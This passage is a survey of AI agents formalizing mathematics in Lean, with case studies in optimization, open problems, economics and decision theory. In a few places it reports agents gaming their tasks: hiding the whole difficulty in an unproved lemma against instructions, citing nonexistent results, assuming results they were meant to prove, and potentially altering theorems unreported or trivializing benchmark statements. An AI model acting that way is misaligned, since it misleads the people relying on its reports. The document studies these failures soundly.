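ProofLoom has formalized 33 algorithms so far in about 491,000 lines of Lean, roughly 15,000 lines per algorithm. SOptLib adds 110,000 lines with 2,399 declarations. Many of these declarations connect existing pieces of mathematics. For one paper, a formula for the divergence between two Gaussian distributions was already available in ordinary coordinates, but the agent had defined its Gaussians on an abstract space. It had to revise that definition and prove the two descriptions agree before it could use the formula.

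It is unclear how much SOptLib helped. ProofLoom built the library while working on the textbook algorithms and had it from the start for the research papers, yet its lead over Archon was 1.4 points in both groups. The scale ends at 7, which leaves little room for a larger lead, and the papers may have been harder. Wang and colleagues don't report a run without the library, which would have been more informative.

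The work also turned up 28 errors in the published sources. One is in the paper that introduced sharpness-aware minimization, a method for training neural networks. A theorem there assumes that adding random noise of scale ρ to the network's parameters doesn't reduce the expected loss, but the proof uses this assumption for a smaller scale σ. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with the loss

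ℓ(x) = 0.5 − 0.2 cos x + 0.1 cos 2x

At x = 0, the loss is 0.4. With ρ = 2, the average loss under noise is about 0.473, so the assumption holds. The proof's formula then gives σ ≈ 0.75, where the average is about 0.382, so the step fails. An agent trying to finish the proof could have changed the theorem without reporting it. ProofLoom's rule is to keep the original statement on record and report the corrected one separately.

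Decision theory has many published proofs that a system like this could follow, but Wang and colleagues tested theirs only on stochastic optimization, which rests on parts of mathematics that Mathlib covers well. They say that more abstract fields and less detailed proofs need further testing.

### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which was used to try to prove statements that nobody had proved, whereas ProofLoom formalizes known proofs. AlphaProof Nexus receives a Lean file with the definitions and the target theorem. It can add its own lemmas and auxiliary definitions, but people or another model must first state the problem.

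The team built four versions. In the basic agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately, each editing a proof and reading Lean's errors. The second version can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized prover. The third has no AlphaProof, but its copies share a pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look. The full agent has both AlphaProof and the shared pool, and the team used it for the main experiments:

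| Problems | Attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 353 | 9 solved |
| Conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences | 492 | 44 proved |
| Algebraic geometry | 8, of which 4 open | 2 open problems solved |
| Convex optimization | not given | a sharper convergence rate for one algorithm |
| Graph theory | not given | a 1996 conjecture and a variant of another |
| Quantum optics | not given | several conjectures |

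The nine Erdős solutions come from seven numbered problems, and two of them are variants of the main question.

Tsoukalas and colleagues write that their successes are concentrated in areas where Mathlib is mature, such as combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory. But most of the problems they tried came from those areas, so their data don't establish that Mathlib's maturity made the difference. The solve rate was highest in algebraic geometry, at two of four open problems, though the team probably chose those four with more care than the 353 Erdős problems.

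The problems from other fields also required few new notions. The best-known algebraic geometry result can be stated without any geometry. It concerns two monomials of equal degree in three variables. If you count the monomials of each degree that divide at least one of them, the square of each count is at least the product of the counts for the degrees just below and above. The quantum optics conjectures are about graphs with colored edges. So AlphaProof Nexus did well on some questions from fields with little formal mathematics, but it has not been shown to handle a question that depends on a long chain of missing definitions.

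The agent's failures suggest that such a question would be difficult. When it couldn't solve a problem, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target, even when instructed not to. It also cited nonexistent results from the literature. Fewer people could recognize an invented result in a new field, although Lean would still reject a proof that relied on one without proving it.

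The team compared the four versions on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic agent, which has no specialized prover, solved all nine. AlphaProof alone solved none, though it ran without its expensive training on variants. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two hard problems, but about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. Because the full agent had already solved these nine problems, the test can't show how many of the original 353 the basic agent would have solved.

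For the integer sequences, Gemini wrote the formal statements, and the agent had to prove that each definition gave the correct first few terms before it could attempt the conjecture. This check takes little effort and helps catch bad definitions. It would work in decision theory too, where an agent could first have to prove, for example, that a definition of rational preference admits ordinary expected-utility preferences and excludes cyclic ones. It would not catch every mistake. People still reviewed the sequence proofs by hand, and on one problem in additive combinatorics, the agent solved a real-valued version when the mathematician who posed it had meant the complex-valued one.

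### Proofs with millions of lines

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required far more missing theory than any of these problems. A community project led by Buzzard had been working toward one since 2024. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The agents needed a way to find and reuse each other's results. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, describes Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the statements in one tree, records which proofs depend on which, and lets agents search in ordinary English. Early attempts without the platform failed. This fits the GenLimitLib results for theorems that rest on a lot of earlier material. The project also shows that agents can build such a library themselves, at least when the proof is already known and the definitions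 are standard among experts.

The largest effort so far in software verification had a different balance between definitions and proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern 239 small test programs that feed input to these libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They show that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives the total length as 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per test program.

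Most of the project's 180 million lines are probably about the details of particular programs. The main new part was a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, which the 239 programs could share, and the property to prove was essentially the same each time. The line count therefore doesn't mean that the project needed 70 times as much theory as Mathlib contains.

"The program doesn't crash" is also easier to define than "the program does its job". An image decoder could run without crashing and still produce the wrong picture. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this being true, but ProofLoom's results point the same way. Decision theory would be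 closer to the harder case, since people disagree about what its central notions should mean.

### OpenAI's Lean proofs

About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to the Xena post on proofs checked in Lean. OpenAI also released a Lean version of its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to *The Mathocalypse*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month. A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, in which each value of one variable permits exactly one value of the other. The conjecture is that for every small ε > 0, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε.

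Even stating the theorem requires definitions of computation, polynomial time and NP-hardness. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, so its central idea can't have come from an existing library. This is strong evidence that the best current systems can work without existing formal groundwork.

A new field also needs material that later proofs can reuse. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. Proofs can be shortened by proving each repeated piece once and then citing it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible reduction in length, and OpenAI's achieve 31%. For proofs that use no automatic tactics, the figures are 86% and 55%. Removing unnecessary intermediate claims would shorten 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

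These figures probably overstate the difference between AI and human authors, because Mathlib's reviewers ask contributors to tidy their code, and most research code gets no such review. The AI and human proofs also cover different subjects. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026), which examines nine Lean repositories, also finds that agents formalize mathematics differently from how people would like. Aryal measured proofs and not definitions, so the results don't show how many new definitions OpenAI's projects introduced. But they suggest that an agent can finish a hard proof in a new field without building a good library for the next proof.

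### Failures, human help and cost

A checked proof shows that a system can succeed at least once, but not how often it succeeds, and most announcements leave out the failures. Someone who read only that Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days would not know that earlier attempts had failed. Tsoukalas and colleagues are unusually open about their success rate, which was 2.5% on Erdős problems. The Decoder reported that Tao had put AI's success rate on these problems at 1–2%, with most of the successes on easier ones. Both figures predate OpenAI's October results, so current systems would probably do better.

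Failed attempts also raise the cost per solution. AlphaProof Nexus spent a few hundred dollars on each Erdős problem it solved. If it spent the same on each of the 344 problems it didn't solve, the total cost per solution would be about 39 times as high, or roughly $12,000 at $300 per problem. The true figure may be higher, because the agent stops early when it finds a proof and otherwise runs to its limit.

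The amount of human help varies widely between projects that sound alike. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the paper on Archon, lists several examples. Two experts worked with an agent on one theorem in analysis, and a mathematician guided another agent for ten days on a result in mathematical physics. The agent Gauss worked from the original paper to formalize the solution to the sphere packing problem in 24 dimensions, but for 8 dimensions it started from a detailed plan that people had prepared.

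Theorem's *lf-lean* shows how a project can report such help. The task was to translate 1,276 statements from a textbook on the Rocq proof assistant into Lean and verify the translations. Models completed 97% by themselves. People then solved six extremely difficult ones, less than 0.5% of the total, in about two days of work. The models finished the remaining 2.5% only after that.

None of these projects compared its results with results on equally hard problems in fields that Mathlib covers. LAMP came closest by also running its agent on 32 competition problems. With Kimi K2.6, the agent solved 97% of the theorems about words, a field Mathlib doesn't cover, and 97% of the competition problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 89% of the theorems and 34% of the competition problems. Claude probably did worse on the competition problems because they were harder for it and came without a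 library written for the purpose, not because Mathlib covers their field.

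## Formal work in decision theory, game theory and economics

People began formalizing decision theory and related fields long before language models could help. Tobias Nipkow verified Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, two impossibility results about voting, in the proof assistant Isabelle in 2008. Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk did the same for the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem in 2018. A Lean prover can't use Isabelle proofs, so others have since redone this work in Lean and added a good deal of game theory and economics.

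The Lean projects were meant to build libraries or verify particular results, so none is a controlled test of provers on decision theory. They are still useful evidence about what was missing, how much of it a model could write, and what went wrong.

### Lotteries and the independence axiom

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about choices between lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome in a finite set a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If p and r are lotteries and α is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)r runs p with probability α and r otherwise. As before, p ≽ q means that p is at least as good as q, and p ≻ q means that p is strictly better.

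The theorem assumes four axioms about ≽. The relation must be complete (any two lotteries are comparable) and transitive. Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better. The continuity axiom rules out lotteries that are infinitely better or worse than others. Given these axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q.

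Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized this theorem in Lean. (Jingyuan Li of Lingnan University is not the Li who scrambled the names in the Natural Number Game.) One of Li's examples illustrates independence with three outcomes:

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| q | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| r | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.6p + 0.4r | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
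| 0.6q + 0.4r | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Anyone who strictly prefers p to q must also strictly prefer 0.6p + 0.4r to 0.6q + 0.4r.

Mathlib already has many of the ingredients:

| Mathlib has | Li had to write |
|---|---|
| Real numbers, finite sums and greatest lower bounds | A type of lotteries and the mixing operation |
| Transitive relations and total relations | The continuity and independence axioms |
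| Tactics for algebra and linear inequalities | Facts about how preferences behave under mixing |
| The standard simplex, which is the set of all probability vectors of a given length | The utility theorem |

Li's lotteries are the same set as the standard simplex, and Mathlib has a proof that mixtures of its points stay inside it. Li defined lotteries from scratch and so had to prove this again.

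One direction of the theory needs almost nothing beyond Mathlib. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, written EU. The expected utility of a mixture is the mixture of the expected utilities, so

EU(αp + (1 − α)r) − EU(αq + (1 − α)r) = α(EU(p) − EU(q))

and the two differences have the same sign whenever α is positive. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for the three outcomes, p is worth 8.5 and q is worth 6. After mixing, the values are 5.7 and 4.2, so the gap has shrunk from 2.5 to 1.5 but still favors p. Li's Lean proof that such preferences satisfy independence takes about twenty lines, most of them linear arithmetic. As with TaoBench's squeeze theorem, the new definitions unfold into statements about real numbers, so a prover trained on Mathlib should find this easy.

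Going from the axioms to a utility function is harder, because a preference relation doesn't unfold into anything. The prover has only the axioms to work with. An early step is to show that if p ≻ q, then p is also better than every mixture αp + (1 − α)q with α strictly between 0 and 1. The trick is to apply independence with p itself as the third lottery and weight 1 − α:

- Mixing p with p gives (1 − α)p + αp, which is just p.
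- Mixing q with p gives (1 − α)q + αp, which is the mixture in question.

Since p ≻ q, independence implies that the first of these is better. This step uses the fact that mixing a lottery with itself changes nothing. The algebra takes one line, but Li's code repeats it four times across three results, where a mature library would prove it once as a supporting lemma and cite it.

The rest of the proof fixes a best outcome and a worst outcome. For every other outcome x, it defines u(x) as the weight on the best outcome at which a mixture of best and worst is as good as x. The proof then shows that any lottery is as good as the mixture whose weight on the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility. No tactic will produce this construction, but a language model's training data surely includes textbooks that contain it.

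In the main text, Li mentions no help from a language model and gives no cost, so we can't judge from this project how well a prover would have done.

### A continuity axiom that is too strong

Textbooks usually state the continuity axiom for three lotteries with p ≻ q ≻ r. The axiom requires that some mixture of p and r be better than q and another be worse, both with weights strictly between 0 and 1.

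Li's printed axiom has the same conclusion but a weaker condition. It requires only p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q may be equal to p. In that case the axiom supplies a weight α strictly between 0 and 1 for which

αp + (1 − α)r ≻ p

But the step proved above, applied to p and r, gives

p ≻ αp + (1 − α)r

These can't both hold. The only assumption was that p ≻ r, so no lottery can be strictly better than another. The axioms as printed therefore allow only indifference between all lotteries. Any constant utility function represents that preference, so the existence theorem is true but almost trivial.

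Lean accepted the proof because every step from the axioms is valid. Li presents the new axiom as more precise than the classical one, but the paper contains two signs of the problem. Li's proof shows that the weight at which a mixture of p and r matches q is always below 1, but when q is p, the weight has to be exactly 1. Li also reports checking that expected-utility preferences satisfy all the axioms, while the printed code proves only independence. An attempt to prove continuity would have failed when q equals p. To fix this, the axiom only needs to require p ≻ q and q ≻ r, and the proof needs to handle ties separately.

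The same paper includes, for demonstration, a placeholder preference over four stocks under which every lottery is at least as good as every other. This is complete indifference, which happens to be the only preference that satisfies the axioms.

A companion paper, *Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions* (Li, 2025), has a definition with a misleading name. One lottery over amounts of money first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to pay more than the threshold. By the standard theorem, everyone who prefers more money to less then ranks the dominating lottery at least as high, whatever their exact utility function. To avoid general integration theory, Li defines `riemannStieltjesIntegral` to give the right expected value when utility is a step from 0 to 1 at some threshold, and to return 0 for any other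 utility function.

Li discloses this and gives an example. If money is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 and utility is x², the function returns 0, but the true expected utility is about 33. The theorem works for step functions, but an agent searching the library by name could easily mistake this function for an actual integral and prove that every lottery has the same expected utility under x².

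### Two libraries called EconCSLib

Two separate projects, both named *EconCSLib*, built Lean libraries in 2026 for economics and computation, a field that covers auctions, voting, matching and fair division. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from shared definitions, while Garg (2026) starts from research papers and has an agent formalize them one at a time.

| | Bei and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|
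| Lean code | over 40,000 lines | 986,391 lines |
| Contents | over 1,300 theorems and lemmas | 20 papers in full and 4 in part |
| Who chooses the definitions | people | a language model |
| Who writes the proofs | people with AI assistance | a language model |
| Human review of meaning | experts review the shared definitions | 10 of 865 statements from the papers |
| Reported cost | none | about $16,000 for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones |

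The definitions in Bei and colleagues' library are short. A preference is a relation that is reflexive, transitive and total. A game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a payoff function. To represent one player switching strategy, the library uses Mathlib's existing operation for changing a function at a single point, so the existing lemmas about that operation apply directly. Li's definition of a preference, by contrast, applies only to lotteries and includes all the axioms. Anyone using both libraries together would have to prove that the definitions agree where they overlap.

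Much of what the team had to add was general mathematics. The library includes Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which underlies many proofs that games have equilibria, and the duality theorem of linear programming. It also has Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Myerson's theorem on optimal auctions.

This is even more true of Garg's library. Its shared part has about 146,000 lines, more than half of them about probability, including Markov chains, Poisson processes and order statistics. Matching markets, a central topic in the field, take up fewer than 4,000 lines. Garg's two longest formalizations of papers on pricing and admissions each took well over 100,000 lines, much of it needed to express equilibria in measure-theoretic terms. So although little economics had been formalized, most of the work went into background mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Something similar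 happened with ProofLoom in stochastic optimization. Formalizing decision theory with finitely many outcomes would avoid most of this work, but formalizing Savage's theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, would not.

OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote all the Lean code. At first, Garg watched and stepped in when it got stuck. In the paper on surge pricing, for example, the agent wrote long stretches of unnecessary proof because it did not use the fact that the paper's assumptions keep a denominator from being 0. At other times it assumed an intermediate result that it was supposed to prove. Garg had the agent record such lessons in instruction files, and later it could work on a paper overnight without help.

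The $16,000 is the list price of the computation, but OpenAI provided the subscription for free. The list price works out to between $900 and $1,300 per paper, depending on how one counts the unfinished papers, or more if one includes the faster mode that Garg often used. That is affordable for a researcher with one important theorem to check.

The formalizations also exposed mistakes in the papers, none of them fatal. One published bound was off by a factor of 2, and a strict inequality held only if a probability was strictly between 0 and 1. ProofLoom found similar errors in its sources, so provers in new fields will probably be given slightly false statements regularly.

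Both projects could eventually support a proper test of provers. Bei and colleagues list benchmarks for proving agents as future work, and their library already contains precise statements of open problems. One is whether indivisible goods can always be divided so that nobody would envy another person's share if any one item were removed from it. When they wrote, the answer for additive preferences was known for up to three people but not for four or more.

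They plan to state such a problem as "answer ↔ P", where P is the claim and the solver must replace "answer" with true or false. Even here, Lean's check isn't enough, because a prover could replace "answer" with P itself and prove P ↔ P, which someone would have to reject.

### Programs that search for proofs about each other

Some questions in game theory are themselves about proofs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In open-source game theory, the players submit programs that can read each other's code, and a program can base its choice on what it can prove about its opponent.

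*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a version in which proofs have limited length. Its main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem. The usual form of the theorem is that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. "The two copies cooperate" is such a statement, because a short enough proof of it would cause both copies to cooperate.

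To formalize this, Duclaux and colleagues had to specify the system in which the programs look for proofs. Their system, S, is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, with two additional constants for cooperation and defection. An added axiom makes one of them 0 and the other 1 but leaves open which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

They then settled a pairing that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. DupocBot's opponent is CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof, again of at most k symbols, that its opponent will defect. The argument is short:

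1. Exchanging the two actions everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. Since S treats the actions alike, the same exchange turns any proof in S into another proof of equal length.
2. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Exchanging the actions turns one statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
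3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that it cooperates. This is impossible, because S proves only true statements.
4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, but it is a result about S, and Critch, Dennis and Russell had not fixed a particular system. The proof relies heavily on how S is defined. In a system that wrote cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, exchanging the actions would not automatically preserve proof length, so step 2 would need another argument.

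For some pairs, the team could prove only a conditional result. CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with DupocBot, because DupocBot is not CupodBot. DupocBot should cooperate too if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

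Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it does, S can also prove in about n symbols that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction, and logicians don't know whether that is possible. The Lean theorem covers both cases. Both programs cooperate if DupocBot finds a proof, and otherwise DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates. The team reports this second outcome by convention but doesn't assume it in any theorem.

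The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Open-source game theory was new to Lean in this bounded form, but mathematical logic, the closest neighboring field, already had a Lean library called Foundation. The formalization relies on this library, which covers arithmetic and the encoding of proofs as numbers.

Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. In their AI-use statement, the researchers say they also used AI tools for feedback on methods, checking mathematical arguments, literature searches and writing, but not to propose hypotheses, interpret experimental results or set the direction of the research. They don't report the cost or how often the agents failed in the main text.

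Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but the meaning of the results depends on ten definitions that the team lists separately, including those of a program, a proof's length and what it means for a program to play an action. Readers can realistically check ten definitions against the paper, but not 159,000 lines of Lean.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take only a closed box or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the person would take both.

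Evidential decision theory evaluates each act by how much money a person could expect on learning that they had chosen it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

By this standard, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. If m is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000m and taking both is worth $1,000,000m + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every m.

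Mathlib's tactics prove all of this at once:

```
example : (0.99 : ℝ) * 1000000 = 990000 := by norm_num
example : (0.01 : ℝ) * 1000000 + 1000 = 11000 := by norm_num
example (m : ℝ) : (m * 1000000 + 1000) - m * 1000000 = 1000 := by ring
```

In Newcomb's problem, a prover could show that taking one box is rational if a Lean file defines a rational act as one with the highest evidential value, and that taking both is rational if the file uses causal value instead. Lean would accept both proofs, and a prover in training would earn a reward of 1 for each. The theorems don't contradict each other because they define "rational" differently. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about which definition is right, and no proof in Lean could settle that.

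The disagreement can also be hidden in a definition that looks neutral. A common approach in decision theory, due to Leonard Savage, treats an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes, with fixed probabilities for the states. To apply it, someone has to choose the states:

| Act | Million in the box | Box empty | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
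| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, if the states are the contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. If the states are whether the predictor is right, with a fixed probability of 99%, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Both versions use the same definitions of an act and of expected value. A prover given either table would reach the corresponding answer, with no sign that the person who wrote the table had already decided the question by choosing the states.

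A more technical error can also arise from defining evidential value in Lean with Mathlib's conditional probability, which is an obvious choice. When the condition has probability 0, Mathlib by convention assigns probability 0 to everything. If a person is certain to take both boxes, taking one box has probability 0, so its evidential value comes out as $0 instead of $990,000, and taking both ranks higher at $11,000. If a person is certain to take one box, the values are $990,000 for taking one and $0 for taking both. The definition therefore ranks highest whichever act the person was already certain to do. It compiles, and a reader who knows decision theory but not Mathlib would probably think it was correct. A formalizer can avoid the problem by requiring every available act to have a positive probability or by supplying the conditional probabilities directly.

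The same limit applies to much larger calculations. Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, used Lean to analyze tournament data for 14 decks in the Pokémon card game. The most popular deck won only 46.7% of its matches on average and does not appear in the equilibrium they computed. Their main results use a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than usual. Even with a full guarantee, the theorem would only be about winning single matches, and Ramos and Soria acknowledge that players may choose a deck for other reasons, such as consistent results over a long tournament.

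### Why a bad definition can go unnoticed

A wrong definition is easier to miss in a sparsely formalized field than in Mathlib, because fewer proofs depend on it. TaoBench gives the example of "is a Cauchy sequence" defined as `True`. If someone put that definition into Mathlib, the mistake would be obvious within minutes. The theorem that every Cauchy sequence of real numbers converges would become the false claim that every sequence of real numbers converges, so its proof would break, along with many others. In a file that contains only one exercise and the definitions it needs, there would be no other proofs to break.

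But more theorems don't always expose a wrong definition. Defining "Cauchy" as `True` makes the notion too broad, so theorems that assume it become false. Li's continuity axiom is too strict. Every lemma in Li's paper that uses the axiom takes it as an assumption, and a stronger assumption can only make a theorem easier to prove, so any further consequences of the axioms would also have compiled. The mistake would show up only in a theorem that has the axiom as its conclusion, such as "every expected-utility preference satisfies continuity".

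For most of its definitions, Mathlib has many theorems showing that some things satisfy the definition and others don't, because people have used the definitions for years. In a new field, someone has to write such theorems on purpose. For a definition of rational preference, it would be worth proving at least that ordinary expected-utility preferences satisfy it and that some other preferences don't. One that should fail is the preference of a person who always prefers a smaller risk of death and looks at money only to break ties. This person prefers surviving with an extra dollar to merely surviving, and merely surviving to death. But no mixture of the best and worst of these outcomes is better than merely surviving, because every such mixture carries some risk of death. The preference therefore violates continuity, and a definition that admits it is too broad. These proofs are short, and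 a current agent could write them.

*Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) proposes a similar way to evaluate machine-written statements. It would judge a formal statement by whether the proofs that depend on it still compile, much as programmers judge code by running it on test cases. This seems better than checking only whether the statement itself compiles, as many benchmarks do. But a new field may have no dependent proofs to use as tests, and Li's axiom would have passed a test that used the proofs in its own paper.

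Garg uses a language model as a judge instead. One copy of the model, which has not seen the paper, translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and another compares the result with the original. *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* lists this kind of back-translation as an unreliable substitute for checking meaning. Garg acknowledges the method's main weakness, which is that the judge and the agent that wrote the Lean code are the same model and may make the same mistakes.

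People have so far reviewed only 10 statements, all from one of the 24 papers. Even a careful reviewer may check a statement without checking the definitions it depends on. For example, one theorem in that paper is that a certain error is a convex function of quality. A reviewer can confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem, but the statement uses the shared library's definition of convexity, which nobody has checked. Using Mathlib's well-tested definition of a convex function would have made that check unnecessary.

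Another example from Garg's library defines Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options under uncertainty. The method draws a random guess about the value of each option from one's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest guess. Garg admits being unable to tell whether the Lean code matches this. It mostly does, but it represents beliefs with a Mathlib type that allows only countably many possible guesses, and people usually apply the method with continuous distributions, such as a normal distribution. That may be harmless in the paper the agent wrote it for. But a later theorem that uses this definition as Thompson sampling in general would cover much less than its name suggests, and if a conjecturer used the definition to write synthetic problems, all of them would have the same restriction.
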